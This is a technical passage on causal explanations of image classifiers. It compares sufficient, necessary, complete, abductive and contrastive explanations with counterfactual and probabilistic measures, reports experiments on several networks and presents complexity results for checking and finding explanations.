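The proof uses monotonicity only in step 2. If S is a multi-context explanation and K contains every masking, we can skip that step, because S then yields the label in the context where only N is masked. So with such a K, multi-context explanations overlap every necessary explanation in any classifier. However, if K contained only the blank image, {E, W} would be a multi-context explanation under the second rule, but it doesn't overlap {T}.

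In a monotonic classifier, any two complete explanations overlap, since each is both sufficient and necessary. In the toy image, {E, T} and {W, T} share the tail. Kelly and Chockler derive the same result for multi-context complete explanations in general. Without monotonicity, ordinary complete explanations can have no regions in common. Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, and gets its label exactly when the visible regions are A alone, B alone, or all three. Then {A} and {B} are both complete explanations.

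The overlap also limits the size of the smallest complete explanation. In a monotonic classifier, the union of a sufficient and a necessary explanation passes both tests, so it contains a complete explanation. If the smallest sufficient explanation has s pixels and the smallest necessary one has n, the smallest complete explanation has at least max(s, n) pixels and at most s + n − 1. Counting regions instead of pixels, the toy image has s = 1 and n = 2, so its smallest complete explanation has exactly two regions.

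Bharti and colleagues prove a similar result for numerical outputs. Let f(x) be the network's output for the original input, and let f_S be its average output when we keep the features in S and draw the others from a chosen distribution, so that f_∅ is the average when we keep none. S is ε-sufficient if f_S is within ε of f(x). N is ε-necessary if removing N brings the average output within ε of f_∅, which is stricter than requiring the label to change. If ε is less than half the distance between f(x) and f_∅, and every larger set containing S is also ε-sufficient, then S and N must overlap. Otherwise, removing N would leave a set that contains S, and its average output would have to be within ε of both f(x) and f_∅, which are too far apart. For the brain scans, the output for the average image was about 0.64, so even for a scan with an output of 1, the result applies only if ε is below 0.18.

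This version requires only that S remain sufficient when features are added to it, so the classifier can be non-monotonic elsewhere. The same weaker condition is enough for labels because step 2 of the proof starts from S.

Bharti and colleagues also have a counterpart to complete explanations, which lets the user trade one property against the other. They look for a small set S that minimizes

α × (distance of f_S from f(x)) + (1 − α) × (distance from f_∅ of the average output without S)

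With α = 1 only sufficiency matters, and with α = 0 only necessity does. If the total is ε for some α in between, the set is at least ε/α-sufficient and ε/(1 − α)-necessary. With α = 1/2, both distances are therefore at most 2ε. On the brain scans, the regions chosen to balance both aims were nearly identical to the necessary ones, because the necessary regions already contained most of the sufficient ones.

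### When the blank image already has the label

If the blank image and the original have different labels, the whole image passes both tests, so we can find a necessary explanation and a complete one among its parts. If the blank image already has the original label, these explanations may not exist. A monotonic classifier then has neither, because revealing pixels never removes that label, so every masked version of the image keeps it. A non-monotonic classifier may still have them if some partial masking changes the label.

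Kelly and Chockler's lemma, that there is always a region whose masking changes the label, therefore needs a condition on the substitute value. They acknowledge this, and their tool ReX checks for the problem automatically.

The problem is likely to arise with medical scans. A completely masked brain scan shows no tumor, so a classifier may well label it "no tumor". The sufficient explanation of that label is then the empty region. Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, point out that a clinician might be able to describe the tumor features that a scan lacks, but existing explanation tools cannot.

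Chockler and Halpern think their definition still applies to "no tumor" if the contexts are possible images rather than maskings. An explanation would then include pixels from all the most likely tumor sites, with values that make a tumor there improbable. They concede that such an explanation seems harder to find than one for "tumor". A tumor can appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious way to rank the pixels. A radiologist explaining the same verdict to a colleague might point to the most suspicious areas and say why they are not tumors.

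In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to negative labels and look for a change to the scan that would make the classifier return "tumor". Their program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumor" and takes the pixel values in that scan's explanation. It then gradually shifts the pixels in a small patch of the negative scan toward those values until the label changes. If the label doesn't change, the program tries a larger patch.

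The program ran once with sufficient explanations and once with complete ones, on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. When only small alterations were allowed, it changed the label more often with complete explanations. With these, it changed the label of 85% of the brain scans at a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, and 67% of the skin lesion images at a distance of 0.48. Complete explanations are generally larger, so the program has more pixel values to choose from, which may account for the advantage. The altered scans show what the classifier responds to and need not look like real disease.

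### Explanations with a minimum confidence

None of these definitions depends on how confident the classifier is, so a small region with confidence 0.04 could explain the label of the washbasin picture, even though the original confidence was 0.6. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a δ-confident explanation, where δ is between 0 and 1. If the original image has confidence c, the region must yield the original label with confidence at least δ × c in every context in K. For the washbasin, δ = 0.5 requires a confidence of at least 0.3. The small region qualifies only if δ is at most 1/15, or about 0.07.

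*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a similar threshold. Its explanations are minimal sets of superpixels (patches of neighboring pixels) that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) criticize another tool, SAG, for relying only on such a threshold, because a region can pass it while a different label scores higher. For example, if the original confidence is 0.3, a region could pass the 90% threshold with 0.28 while another label gets 0.5. A δ-confident explanation has to reach the threshold and also get the original label.

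A small region can also produce more confidence than the whole image. For the ladybug photograph, a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had confidence 0.46 in the full image and 0.5 in a sufficient region. A 1-complete explanation has to reproduce the original confidence exactly, which in Kelly and Chockler's experiments means to four decimal places. They adapted this requirement from work on heat maps, where a map counts as complete if one can recover the network's output from it. (The first version of their paper uses "complete" only in this sense, and calls regions that pass both masking tests "contrastive".)

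Adjustment pixels are the pixels added to a complete explanation to bring its confidence to the original value. In the washbasin picture, the complete explanation had a confidence of about 0.76, so the adjustment pixels had to lower it to 0.6. The network still returned "wash basin" when it received only the adjustment pixels. Pixels that support a label by themselves can therefore reduce its confidence when combined with others, so confidence is not monotonic either.

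The 1-complete explanation of the washbasin covered 82% of the picture. An explanation that large does little to direct anyone's attention, and much of it may only fine-tune the network's confidence. But the adjustment pixels do show that this confidence depended on far more of the picture than the choice of label did.

### Three networks compared

Kelly and Chockler computed all these regions for three networks: ResNet50, the smaller MobileNet, and Swin-T, which uses the transformer architecture. They used about 4,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and two other datasets, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ECSSD, which contains complex scenes. They set masked pixels to 0. ReX ranked the pixels and added them in order until the added pixels yielded the original label with enough confidence and masking them changed the label. A region found this way may contain unnecessary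 pixels, so the sizes are only approximately minimal.

With δ = 1, which requires at least the original confidence, ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and complete explanations. Swin-T also had small sufficient explanations, but its complete explanations were slightly larger than MobileNet's. MobileNet had the largest sufficient explanations and needed the fewest adjustment pixels, from which Kelly and Chockler infer that its complete explanations already account for nearly all of its confidence. When they lowered δ to 0.5, the complete explanations shrank and the sets of adjustment pixels grew.

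Kelly, Chanchal and Blake measured only sufficient regions, using 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. The average region ranged from 5% of the image for one version of ConvNeXt V2 to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. On the 500 images with known correct labels, every network needed a larger region, on average, when it misclassified the image. For the large version of ConvNeXt V2, the average was 7.5% for correct classifications and 12.2% for incorrect ones.

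Kelly and Chockler also recorded the inverse classification, the label the network returns once the complete explanation is masked. ImageNet arranges its labels in a tree of categories, so they counted the steps between the original label and the inverse one. Most distances were short compared with the longest possible path of 24 steps, and the pattern was similar across all three networks and all three datasets. For the ladybug, the inverse label was "leaf beetle". In another photograph, ResNet50 labeled a monkey "colobus", but returned "guenon", another kind of monkey, when the complete explanation was masked. The masked region included the muzzle, which suggests that the network used it to decide between the two labels.

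A few inverse labels were very different from the original labels. MobileNet wrongly labeled one PASCAL VOC image "ox", and the inverse label was "moped", with a confidence of 0.133. The adjustment pixels alone were labeled "picket fence". Kelly and Chockler suggest that the original mistake may explain these results. The masking could also have contributed, because a photograph with a large patch of zeros is unlike the images these networks learned from.

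## How do these definitions relate to logical, probabilistic and counterfactual ones?

A sufficient explanation guarantees the label for one way of filling in the rest of the image, such as with zeros. Logicians use a stricter definition, under which the label must stay the same whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation of a decision on an input x is a minimal set X of features such that, for every possible input x′,

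if x′ has the same values as x on X, then N(x′) = N(x)

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) called such a set a prime-implicant explanation. In logic, a prime implicant of a formula is a minimal combination of facts that makes the formula true. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that a prime implicant is a property of the whole classifier. It explains a particular decision only if the input has the values in the implicant.

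The name "abductive" comes from abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to a hypothesis that would imply it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, translate the classifier into a set of constraints, so that a solver can check the guarantee without trying every input. In one example, a program takes two integers and returns 1 if at least one is positive. For the inputs 3 and 2, either number alone is an abductive explanation of the output. Each explanation has to cover infinitely many inputs, so they could not all be tried one by one.

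Shih and colleagues' main example is a program that decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), entrance exam passed (E) and good grades (G). The program calculates a probability and admits anyone who reaches 50%. Its sixteen decisions come down to one rule:

Admit = (W ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ F ∧ E) ∨ (F ∧ E ∧ G)

An applicant with all four features has three abductive explanations, one for each bracket. A first-time applicant with work experience who failed the exam and has poor grades is rejected, and the only explanation is the failed exam and the poor grades together.

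A second example, a program that guesses a member of Congress's party from 16 votes, shows how much longer explanations can get under the stricter guarantee. For one Republican, three "yes" votes are enough for the label "Republican" if all the other votes are "no". In the terms used for images, those three votes are a smallest sufficient explanation with "no" as the substitute value. To guarantee the label however the member voted on the other issues, an explanation needs at least nine votes. Each of the two shortest such explanations includes some "no" votes, evidence that the substitute value provided in the three-vote explanation. Shih and colleagues prove that the shortest explanations of the two kinds coincide if changing a "no" to a "yes" can never reverse a positive decision.

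### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that we can change, with all the others fixed, to change the label. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "reads" if the text is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. Suppose a text meets all three conditions. Making it long changes the prediction, so {length} is a contrastive explanation. Changing only the thread or only the author has no effect, but changing both does, so {thread, author} is another.

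The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. In the example, the contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}, so the abductive explanations are {length, thread} and {length, author}, the minimal sets that share an element with both.

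The paper lists {length, thread} as the only abductive explanation, but its own theorem shows that this can't be right. If it were the only one, {thread} would be a contrastive explanation by itself. It isn't, because the program still predicts "reads" for a short follow-up by a known author.

The proof needs only two observations:

1. Fixing X guarantees the label exactly when no change outside X can alter it. In other words, no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside X, so X meets all of them.
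2. Changing Y can alter the label exactly when fixing everything outside Y does not guarantee it. In other words, no abductive explanation lies entirely outside Y, so Y meets all of them.

Restricting both statements to minimal sets gives the theorem. Ignatiev and colleagues derive it from Raymond Reiter's 1980s result on diagnosing faulty systems. According to *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), the theorem is the basis of methods for listing all the explanations of a decision.

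For the toy image, where each region is either visible or masked, the abductive explanations are {T} and {E, W}, and the contrastive ones are {E, T} and {W, T}. The same relation holds for the two modified cat rules if we compare necessary explanations with regions that are sufficient in every context. It can fail for regions that are sufficient only from a blank image. Under the rule O = E ∧ (W ∨ ¬G), for example, {E} is sufficient from a blank image but shares no region with the necessary explanation {W}.

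"Contrastive" has a weaker meaning here than in Miller's work, because any other label counts as a change. In Miller's arthropod program, each of a bee's five features is a contrastive explanation by itself, but this doesn't tell us why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly". Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, return to questions of the form "Why P but not Q?". They compute and compare causes for both P and Q, and their framework also covers the smallest contrastive explanations in the older sense.

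### Matching the causal and logical definitions

Kelly and Chockler state several equivalences between causal and logical explanations. They turn each feature into an input variable of a two-layer causal model and each possible input into a context. If the set of contexts K contains all of these, the multi-context sufficient explanations are exactly the abductive explanations. The proof is short because the two definitions are the same condition in different notation.

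The result depends on K containing every possible input, which for an image means every combination of pixel colors, not just the masked versions of one photograph. A region might keep the label "ladybug" under every masking of its own photograph but lose it when pasted into a street scene. It would then be a multi-context explanation for the switch model but would not guarantee the label over all images. A region that has passed the test only on a blank image guarantees even less, so Kelly and Chockler's general statement that causal explanations are equivalent to abductive ones doesn't apply to it.

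Another lemma, which equates multi-context explanations with Halpern's explanations relative to K, also fails if K is too small. Halpern's condition EX3 requires a context in K where the region is visible and the image has its original label. If K contains only the blank image, no context meets this condition, so no region is an explanation in Halpern's sense, although sufficient explanations still exist.

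The lemma about contrastive explanations equates them with single-context sufficient explanations "in the same setting", and equates both with actual causes. This holds only if the blank image is the input whose label we are explaining, because sufficient explanations of "cat" correspond to causes of "not cat" in the blank image.

Even for the blank image, the match holds only if the output has two possible values. Suppose a classifier labels the blank image "wall" and an image with only the whiskers visible "brush". The whiskers are then a contrastive explanation of "wall", but they are not sufficient for "cat". The switch model avoids this problem because O indicates only whether the image has its original label.

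For the original photograph, contrastive explanations match necessary ones instead, but only if masking is the only change allowed. If we can paint in any color, changing a smaller region can be enough to change the label. For example, painting a dog's head over a cat's head can change a label that a gray patch would not. Every necessary explanation still contains a contrastive one, because masking is one of the allowed changes. Similarly, every abductive explanation over all colors contains a region that is sufficient under every masking, but the explanation may have to be larger than that region because it must guarantee the label against more changes.

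### Counterfactual examples and importance scores

A counterfactual example is an altered input that receives a different label, usually one as close as possible to the original. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be the same application with a higher income. The set of features that differ always contains a contrastive explanation, and the example also gives their new values.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) uses actual causation to compare counterfactual examples with the importance scores of LIME and SHAP. It relates counterfactual examples to α, the necessity part of Halpern's goodness measure, and importance scores to β, the sufficiency part. It illustrates the difference with a classifier that returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features range from 0 to 1. For an input with x₁ =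 x₂ = 1, LIME and SHAP rate x₁ much higher because it has the larger coefficient. But lowering either feature alone can change the label, x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49.

To measure both properties, they ask a program for n counterfactual examples for each of N inputs and count how many it finds:

necessity of a feature = (number found when only that feature may change) / (n × N)

sufficiency of a feature = (share found when all features may change) − (share found when that feature must keep its value)

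An exhaustive search on the toy image gives the tail a necessity of 0, because masking it alone never changes the label, and a sufficiency of 1, because nothing can change the label while the tail stays visible. The ears score 0 on both measures.

Mothilal and colleagues used two programs to generate the examples. One uses a method by Sandra Wachter and colleagues that minimizes a combined penalty for missing the desired label and differing from the original input. The other, DiCE, also rewards variety among the examples. The researchers tested 200 inputs from each of three datasets: Adult-Income (8 features), LendingClub (8 features) and German-Credit (20 features).

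On German-Credit, none of the top three features from LIME or SHAP had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced nearly all the counterfactual examples requested. Holding any one of the top three features fixed made almost no difference on German-Credit or Adult-Income, so each feature's sufficiency was close to 0. LendingClub was a partial exception because the lender's own grade for each loan dominates the prediction. LIME ranked this grade first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual example, but sufficiency still stayed below 20% with DiCE.

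The comparison is uneven, since on German-Credit it compares one feature with the other 17 combined. A single feature seldom guarantees a decision, and a search that finds no counterfactual example does not prove that none exists. On LendingClub, the top feature had higher sufficiency with Wachter's method than with DiCE, partly because Wachter's method had trouble finding several different examples. But the results show that we can't tell from a high importance score whether a feature would pass either test.

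The same programs can produce importance scores if we count how often each feature changes in their counterfactual examples. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25, and it could become negative with more examples per input. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were DiCE's top two for 98% of inputs. Wachter's method ranked LIME's 16th feature first. In a hospital admissions dataset with 222 features, even LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation with each other. LIME's third-ranked feature there yielded nearly twice as many counterfactual examples as its first or second, because the third-ranked feature was the nurse's urgency rating for about a quarter of the patients.

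*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that the two kinds of score, Shapley values and counts of changed features, are equal if the counterfactual examples meet certain conditions. DiCE and Wachter's method evidently produced examples that did not meet these conditions.

### Must an explanation contain a whole cause?

Chockler and Halpern object that Mothilal and colleagues changed Halpern's definition of explanation in three ways. The changed definition requires an explanation to contain a whole actual cause in every relevant context, not just part of one. It also lets contingencies take values that the variables did not actually have, and it fixes K as the set of all possible inputs.

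Because of the first change, only all three votes together explain the victory in the election where one vote out of three is enough, while Halpern's definition accepts A's vote alone. Chockler and Halpern similarly conclude that if a picture of a cat has several sufficient regions, only all of them together would count as an explanation.

This overstates the requirement for the cat. In the toy image, the complete explanations {E, T} and {W, T} already meet the stricter condition, though neither contains every sufficient region. For any monotonic classifier, the condition amounts to requiring a complete explanation. A complete explanation is reasonable to want, but it is a poor answer for someone who only wants to know what was enough for the label.

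The voting example also depends on the second change. If contingencies may take values that never occurred, we can suppose that B and C did not vote, and then A's vote decides the election. A's vote is therefore a cause by itself under the definition Mothilal and colleagues state, as it would be under the 2001 and 2005 versions, so it counts as an explanation. The objection applies to the but-for test they use in practice. Chockler and Halpern regard the second change as an oversight.

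They then show, in their Theorem 2, that the simpler approach still gives valid results. For the two-layer model of an image classifier, and for positive α and β, X = x is a partial explanation of O = o with goodness (α, β) if:

- forcing X to x produces the label o with probability at least β;
- no smaller part of X = x reaches β;
- among inputs where X = x and the label is o, the share in which some change to X alone removes the label is at least α.

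The last condition replaces actual causes with but-for tests, which are easier to run but may underestimate necessity. Suppose each region of the toy image is visible half the time, independently of the others. When the tail is visible, masking it removes the label unless the ears and whiskers are both visible, so the but-for test succeeds in 3/4 of those cases. Theorem 2 therefore gives the tail a goodness of (3/4, 1). Its goodness is (1, 1) under Halpern's full definition, because the tail is part of an actual cause whenever it is visible.

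### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined two probabilities for a possible cause X and an outcome Y, each either 1 or 0:

probability of necessity = Pr(Y would be 0 if we set X to 0 | X = 1 and Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency = Pr(Y would be 1 if we set X to 1 | X = 0 and Y = 0)

The probability of necessity applies when the cause and the outcome both occurred, and the probability of sufficiency applies when neither did. For someone who took an aspirin and whose headache went away, the probability of necessity is the chance that the headache would have persisted without the aspirin.

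*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, by Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, defines necessity differently. Its sufficiency is Pr(label | feature present), and its necessity is the reverse, Pr(feature present | label). These are the precision and recall of a classifier that uses the feature to predict the label. The table compares the measures for the toy image, again with each region visible half the time. Watson and colleagues' sufficiency equals Halpern's β here because the regions are independent.

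| Region | Pearl's necessity | Pearl's sufficiency | Halpern's α | Halpern's β | Watson and colleagues' necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Ears | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5/8 | 1/2 |

The grass never affects the label, but only Pearl's measures and α give it 0. Its β is 5/8 because the classifier returns "cat" that often regardless of the grass. Pearl's sufficiency excludes those cases by counting only inputs that lack the label. Watson and colleagues' necessity is 1/2 for the grass because it is visible in half of all images, whatever their label.

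Reversing the condition lets us calculate how much of the label several explanations cover together. The tail is visible in 4/5 of the images that the toy classifier labels "cat", and adding the combination of ears and whiskers covers the rest. Watson and colleagues point out that Pearl's probabilities have no counterpart to this. In their terms, Pearl's necessity is how sufficient the absence of the feature is for the opposite outcome.

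Their program, LENS, lists all the minimal sets of features that reach a chosen level of sufficiency and reports how much of the label they cover. On credit and email data, its best set of each size was more sufficient than the same number of top features from SHAP. They also prove that the quantity SHAP uses to calculate Shapley values is a measure of sufficiency. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average increase in sufficiency from adding that feature to other sets, many of which nobody would offer as an explanation.

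### Causes outside the classifier

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) introduces LEWIS, a system that applies Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to people who share certain attributes. In an example with German credit data, a program has rejected a loan application from Maeve. The purpose of her loan has a sufficiency score of 28%, meaning that the program would have approved the loan with probability 28% if its purpose had been furniture. For Irrfan, whose loan the program approved, credit history has a necessity score of 53%, which is the probability that the program would have rejected him if his credit history had been worse.

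LEWIS needs probabilities because it is meant to cover changes in the world, where a different credit history might come with different savings. It would not need them if we could just rerun the program with only one value changed. Records of past applicants do not show how each person's other attributes would have changed, so in general they only limit the score to a range.

Suppose the program approves 80% of applicants with a good credit history and 40% of those with a bad one, and no other factor influences both the history and the decision. Of 100 applicants with a good history, 80 get a loan, and 40 would get one if their history were bad. If a good history never causes a rejection, those 40 are all among the 80 who were approved. The other 40 approved applicants owe their loans to their history, so the necessity score is 50%. Without this assumption, as many as 20 of the 40 who would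 get a loan with a bad history could be the 20 who were rejected with a good one. Then 60 of the 80 approved applicants would have been rejected with a bad history, and the score would be 75%. The records are therefore compatible with any score from 50% to 75%.

LEWIS can also score attributes the program never receives. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set prices according to how close customers lived to competitors' stores. The pricing program did not use income, but people with low incomes tended to live farther from those stores and so paid more. Masking inputs cannot reveal the effect of income, because income is not an input.

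Galhotra and colleagues call non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency incorrect and misleading. Watson and colleagues object that these terms have well-established meanings in logic and statistics. The toy image gives each side some support. The coverage of 1 for the two "cat" explanations is useful, but it would be a mistake to read the grass's score of 1/2 as a sign of influence.

Leopoldo Bertossi and co-authors combined probability with degree of responsibility in 2020. To compute their score, we may first change some other features, as long as the label stays the same. We then draw a random value for the feature being scored, measure the average drop in the output, and divide by one plus the number of features changed beforehand. To score the tail, for example, we first mask the ears, which leaves the label "cat". If the tail is then visible half the time, O falls from 1 to an average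 of 1/2, so the score is (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. The plain degree of responsibility is 1/2, because it is based on the most damaging change rather than the average.

Bharti and colleagues, whose brain-scan experiments measured changes in a network's average output, also use probabilities without modeling how the features affect one another. They connect their combined measure of sufficiency and necessity to Shapley values and to conditional independence, in which some features add no information about the output once others are known. Many of the common explanation methods they evaluated did not reliably identify sufficient or necessary features.

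### Earlier versions in machine learning

Several researchers reached similar definitions without using causal models. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi used both masking tests, as did Dabkowski and Gal. Both pairs searched for small, effective regions but did not define a minimal set and prove its properties.

Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, are closer to abductive explanations. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and under which randomly drawn inputs get the same label with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.9. The program looks for an anchor that applies to as many inputs as possible. Shih and colleagues describe anchors as a probabilistic extension of their own explanations, which correspond to a probability of 1.

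Anchors estimates the probability by sampling and can miss its target threshold. When Watson and colleagues ran it on 100 credit applications with a threshold of 0.9, it fell short on 14% of them, while LENS always reached 0.9.

The choice of replacement also affects the size of the explanation. For the seven-word text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", which a network correctly labeled negative, Anchors needed six of the words. LENS started with every word replaced by a placeholder for unknown words and found that restoring either "choose" or "even" was enough. LENS tested only one replacement for each missing word, while Anchors tried many.

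In 2019, Brandon Carter and colleagues defined a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the classifier's score above a threshold when all other features are treated as missing. This is a sufficient explanation with a minimum score. Their method finds one such subset, removes it, and searches the remaining features for another, until the features left no longer reach the threshold. Masking all the subsets together therefore brings the score below the threshold, just as masking a necessary explanation removes a label. On the toy image, the method finds {T} and {E, W}.

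The definitions differ in what they vary, what they hold fixed and how much they guarantee:

| Definition | What varies | What stays fixed | Guarantee or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanation | Nothing; one substitute fills the rest | The region | The label with that substitute |
| Multi-context sufficient explanation | The rest, across the contexts in K | The region | The label in every context in K |
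| Abductive explanation | The rest, across all possible values | The listed features | The label for every such input |
| Anchor | The rest, at random | The listed conditions | The label with at least a chosen probability |
| Necessary explanation | The region, by masking | The rest | Loss of the label with that substitute |
| Contrastive explanation | The listed features, across all possible values | The rest | At least one change that alters the label |
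| Mothilal and colleagues' necessity | One feature, as a program searches for examples | The rest | Share of requested counterfactual examples that the program finds |
| Pearl's necessity, also used in LEWIS | The feature, where it and the outcome are both present | Whatever the feature does not affect | Share of cases that lose the outcome |
| Pearl's sufficiency, also used in LEWIS | The feature, where it and the outcome are both absent | Whatever the feature does not affect | Share of cases that gain the outcome |
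| Watson and colleagues' necessity | The input, among those with the label | The label | Share of these inputs that have the feature |

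## Can causal explanations be computed?

The toy image has only four regions, so we can find its explanations by trying all 16 possible maskings. A 224 × 224-pixel photograph has 2^50,176 possible maskings, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

We can easily check that a region yields the original label by masking everything else and running the classifier once. But an explanation must also be minimal, and unless the classifier is monotonic, any smaller part of the region might yield the label too. A region of 500 pixels has about 3 × 10^150 smaller parts. With only black-box access, we have to test all of them to be certain that the region is minimal. Inspecting the classifier might allow a shortcut, and complexity theory helps to judge whether one exists.

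### How hard is it to check a cause?

A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Causal explanations involve several harder classes:

- **NP** contains yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. An example is whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The assignment itself is the proof.
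- **co-NP** contains questions where a "no" has such a proof. An example is whether a formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment makes it true. One satisfying assignment refutes this.
- **DP** contains questions that combine an NP question with a co-NP question and ask whether both answers are "yes".
- **Σ₂^P** contains questions where a "yes" has a short proof, but checking the proof may itself be a co-NP question.
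- **FP^NP[log n]** contains values that a program can calculate in polynomial time if it may ask an NP solver a few questions, their number growing only with the logarithm of the input's size.

A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for a complete problem in any of these five classes, and most experts doubt that one exists.

Halpern proved that checking whether something is an actual cause under the 2015 definition is DP-complete. A DP problem combines an NP condition with a co-NP condition, which here are AC2 and AC3. AC2 is in NP because, given a contingency and new values for the candidate cause, one calculation shows whether the outcome disappears. AC3 is in co-NP because a proper subset of the candidate cause that also satisfies AC2 refutes it.

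Causality is generally harder to decide under the earlier versions of the definition. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz analyzed the 2001 version in 2002. Gadi Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and Alexander Ivrii analyzed the 2005 version in 2014, introducing the class D₂^P, which combines Σ₂^P with Π₂^P just as DP combines NP with co-NP. Chockler and colleagues added the results for image classifiers.

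| Definition and model | Checking a cause |
|---|---|
| 2001 version, any model | Σ₂^P-complete |
| 2001 version, on/off variables | NP-complete |
| 2005 version, any model | D₂^P-complete |
| 2015 version, any model | DP-complete |
| 2015 version, any model, single event | NP-complete |
| 2015 version, two layers of on/off variables | co-NP-complete |
| 2015 version, two layers of on/off variables, single event | polynomial time |

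The two-layer model is easier because contingencies make no difference in it and each switch has only one other position. Checking AC2 therefore takes a single run of the classifier, which leaves only minimality to check. For a single pixel, the only smaller set is the empty set, so two runs are enough, one with the pixel revealed and one with the blank image. If the variables are colors rather than switches, checking AC2 again requires a search, over the possible colors.

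### A formula disguised as a classifier

By Lemma A.2, the co-NP result also applies to sufficient explanations. To prove it, Chockler and colleagues show how to turn any logical formula φ into an artificial classifier, so that checking one explanation reveals whether φ is unsatisfiable:

1. Give each variable X₁, …, Xₙ of the formula a pixel, whose switch is 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. If at least one pixel is masked, let O have the same value as φ.
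3. If every pixel is visible, let O have the opposite value to φ.
4. Ask whether the set of all n pixels is a sufficient explanation.

If φ is unsatisfiable, the full image yields the label and no smaller set of pixels does, so the answer is "yes". If some assignment satisfies φ, the answer is "no". If that assignment makes at least one variable false, revealing only the pixels for the true variables yields the label, so the full set is not minimal. If it makes every variable true, the full set does not yield the label.

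For example, X₁ ∧ ¬X₂ is true when X₁ is true and X₂ is false. Revealing the first pixel alone therefore yields the label, so the pair is not an explanation. With an unsatisfiable formula such as X₁ ∧ ¬X₁ ∧ X₂, the pair is an explanation.

A fast method for checking explanations would therefore also be a fast method for recognizing unsatisfiable formulas. This result concerns the worst case. A network trained on photographs may be much easier to analyze than a classifier built from a difficult formula, but there is no general guarantee.

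### Finding the smallest explanation

Chockler and colleagues also state that calculating the degree of sufficient responsibility is FP^NP[log n]-complete. They use a binary search on the size of the explanation, checking first whether half of the pixels could be enough, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on. For a 224 × 224-pixel image, this takes about 16 questions. Each is an NP question, since a region of the right size that yields the label proves the answer is "yes". To prove hardness, they rely on an earlier result by Chockler and Halpern about finding a satisfying assignment with as few true variables as possible.

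This search gives the size of the smallest explanation in the image. But a pixel's degree depends on the smallest explanation that contains it, which is harder to find. In the toy image, the smallest sufficient region containing the grass is {T, G}, but this is not an explanation because the tail alone is sufficient, and the grass correctly has degree 0. A search for one pixel's degree must therefore check minimality as well as sufficiency, which puts a co-NP question inside an NP one.

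Logicians know this problem as deciding whether a variable is true in some minimal model of a formula. Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in the 1990s that it is Σ₂^P-complete. The theorem's proof therefore works for the smallest explanation in the image but not for the degree of an individual pixel.

### Checking every context

Kelly and Chockler state that checking any of their explanations, including multi-context ones, is co-NP-complete. They call this "somewhat surprising" for multi-context explanations, which must yield the label in every context in K. They argue that any false explanation can be refuted with a short proof, which is either a context in which the region does not yield the label or a smaller region that yields it in every context.

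The argument works if K is a list, because checking the smaller region then takes one run per listed context. If K contains every possible masking, the argument fails because checking the region could take an exponential number of runs, so the region no longer serves as a proof that a program can check in polynomial time.

When K contains every masking, the problem is DP-complete. It is in DP because a region that works in every context still works when pixels are added. To show that a region is minimal, we therefore only need to give, for each of its pixels, one masking that leaves the rest of the region visible but changes the label. These maskings serve as a proof of minimality, so minimality is an NP question, and whether the region works in every context is a co-NP question.

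A small construction shows that the problem is as hard as any in DP. Take two formulas φ and ψ with separate variables, give each variable a pixel, and add one more pixel, A. Let

O = (A ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬φ)

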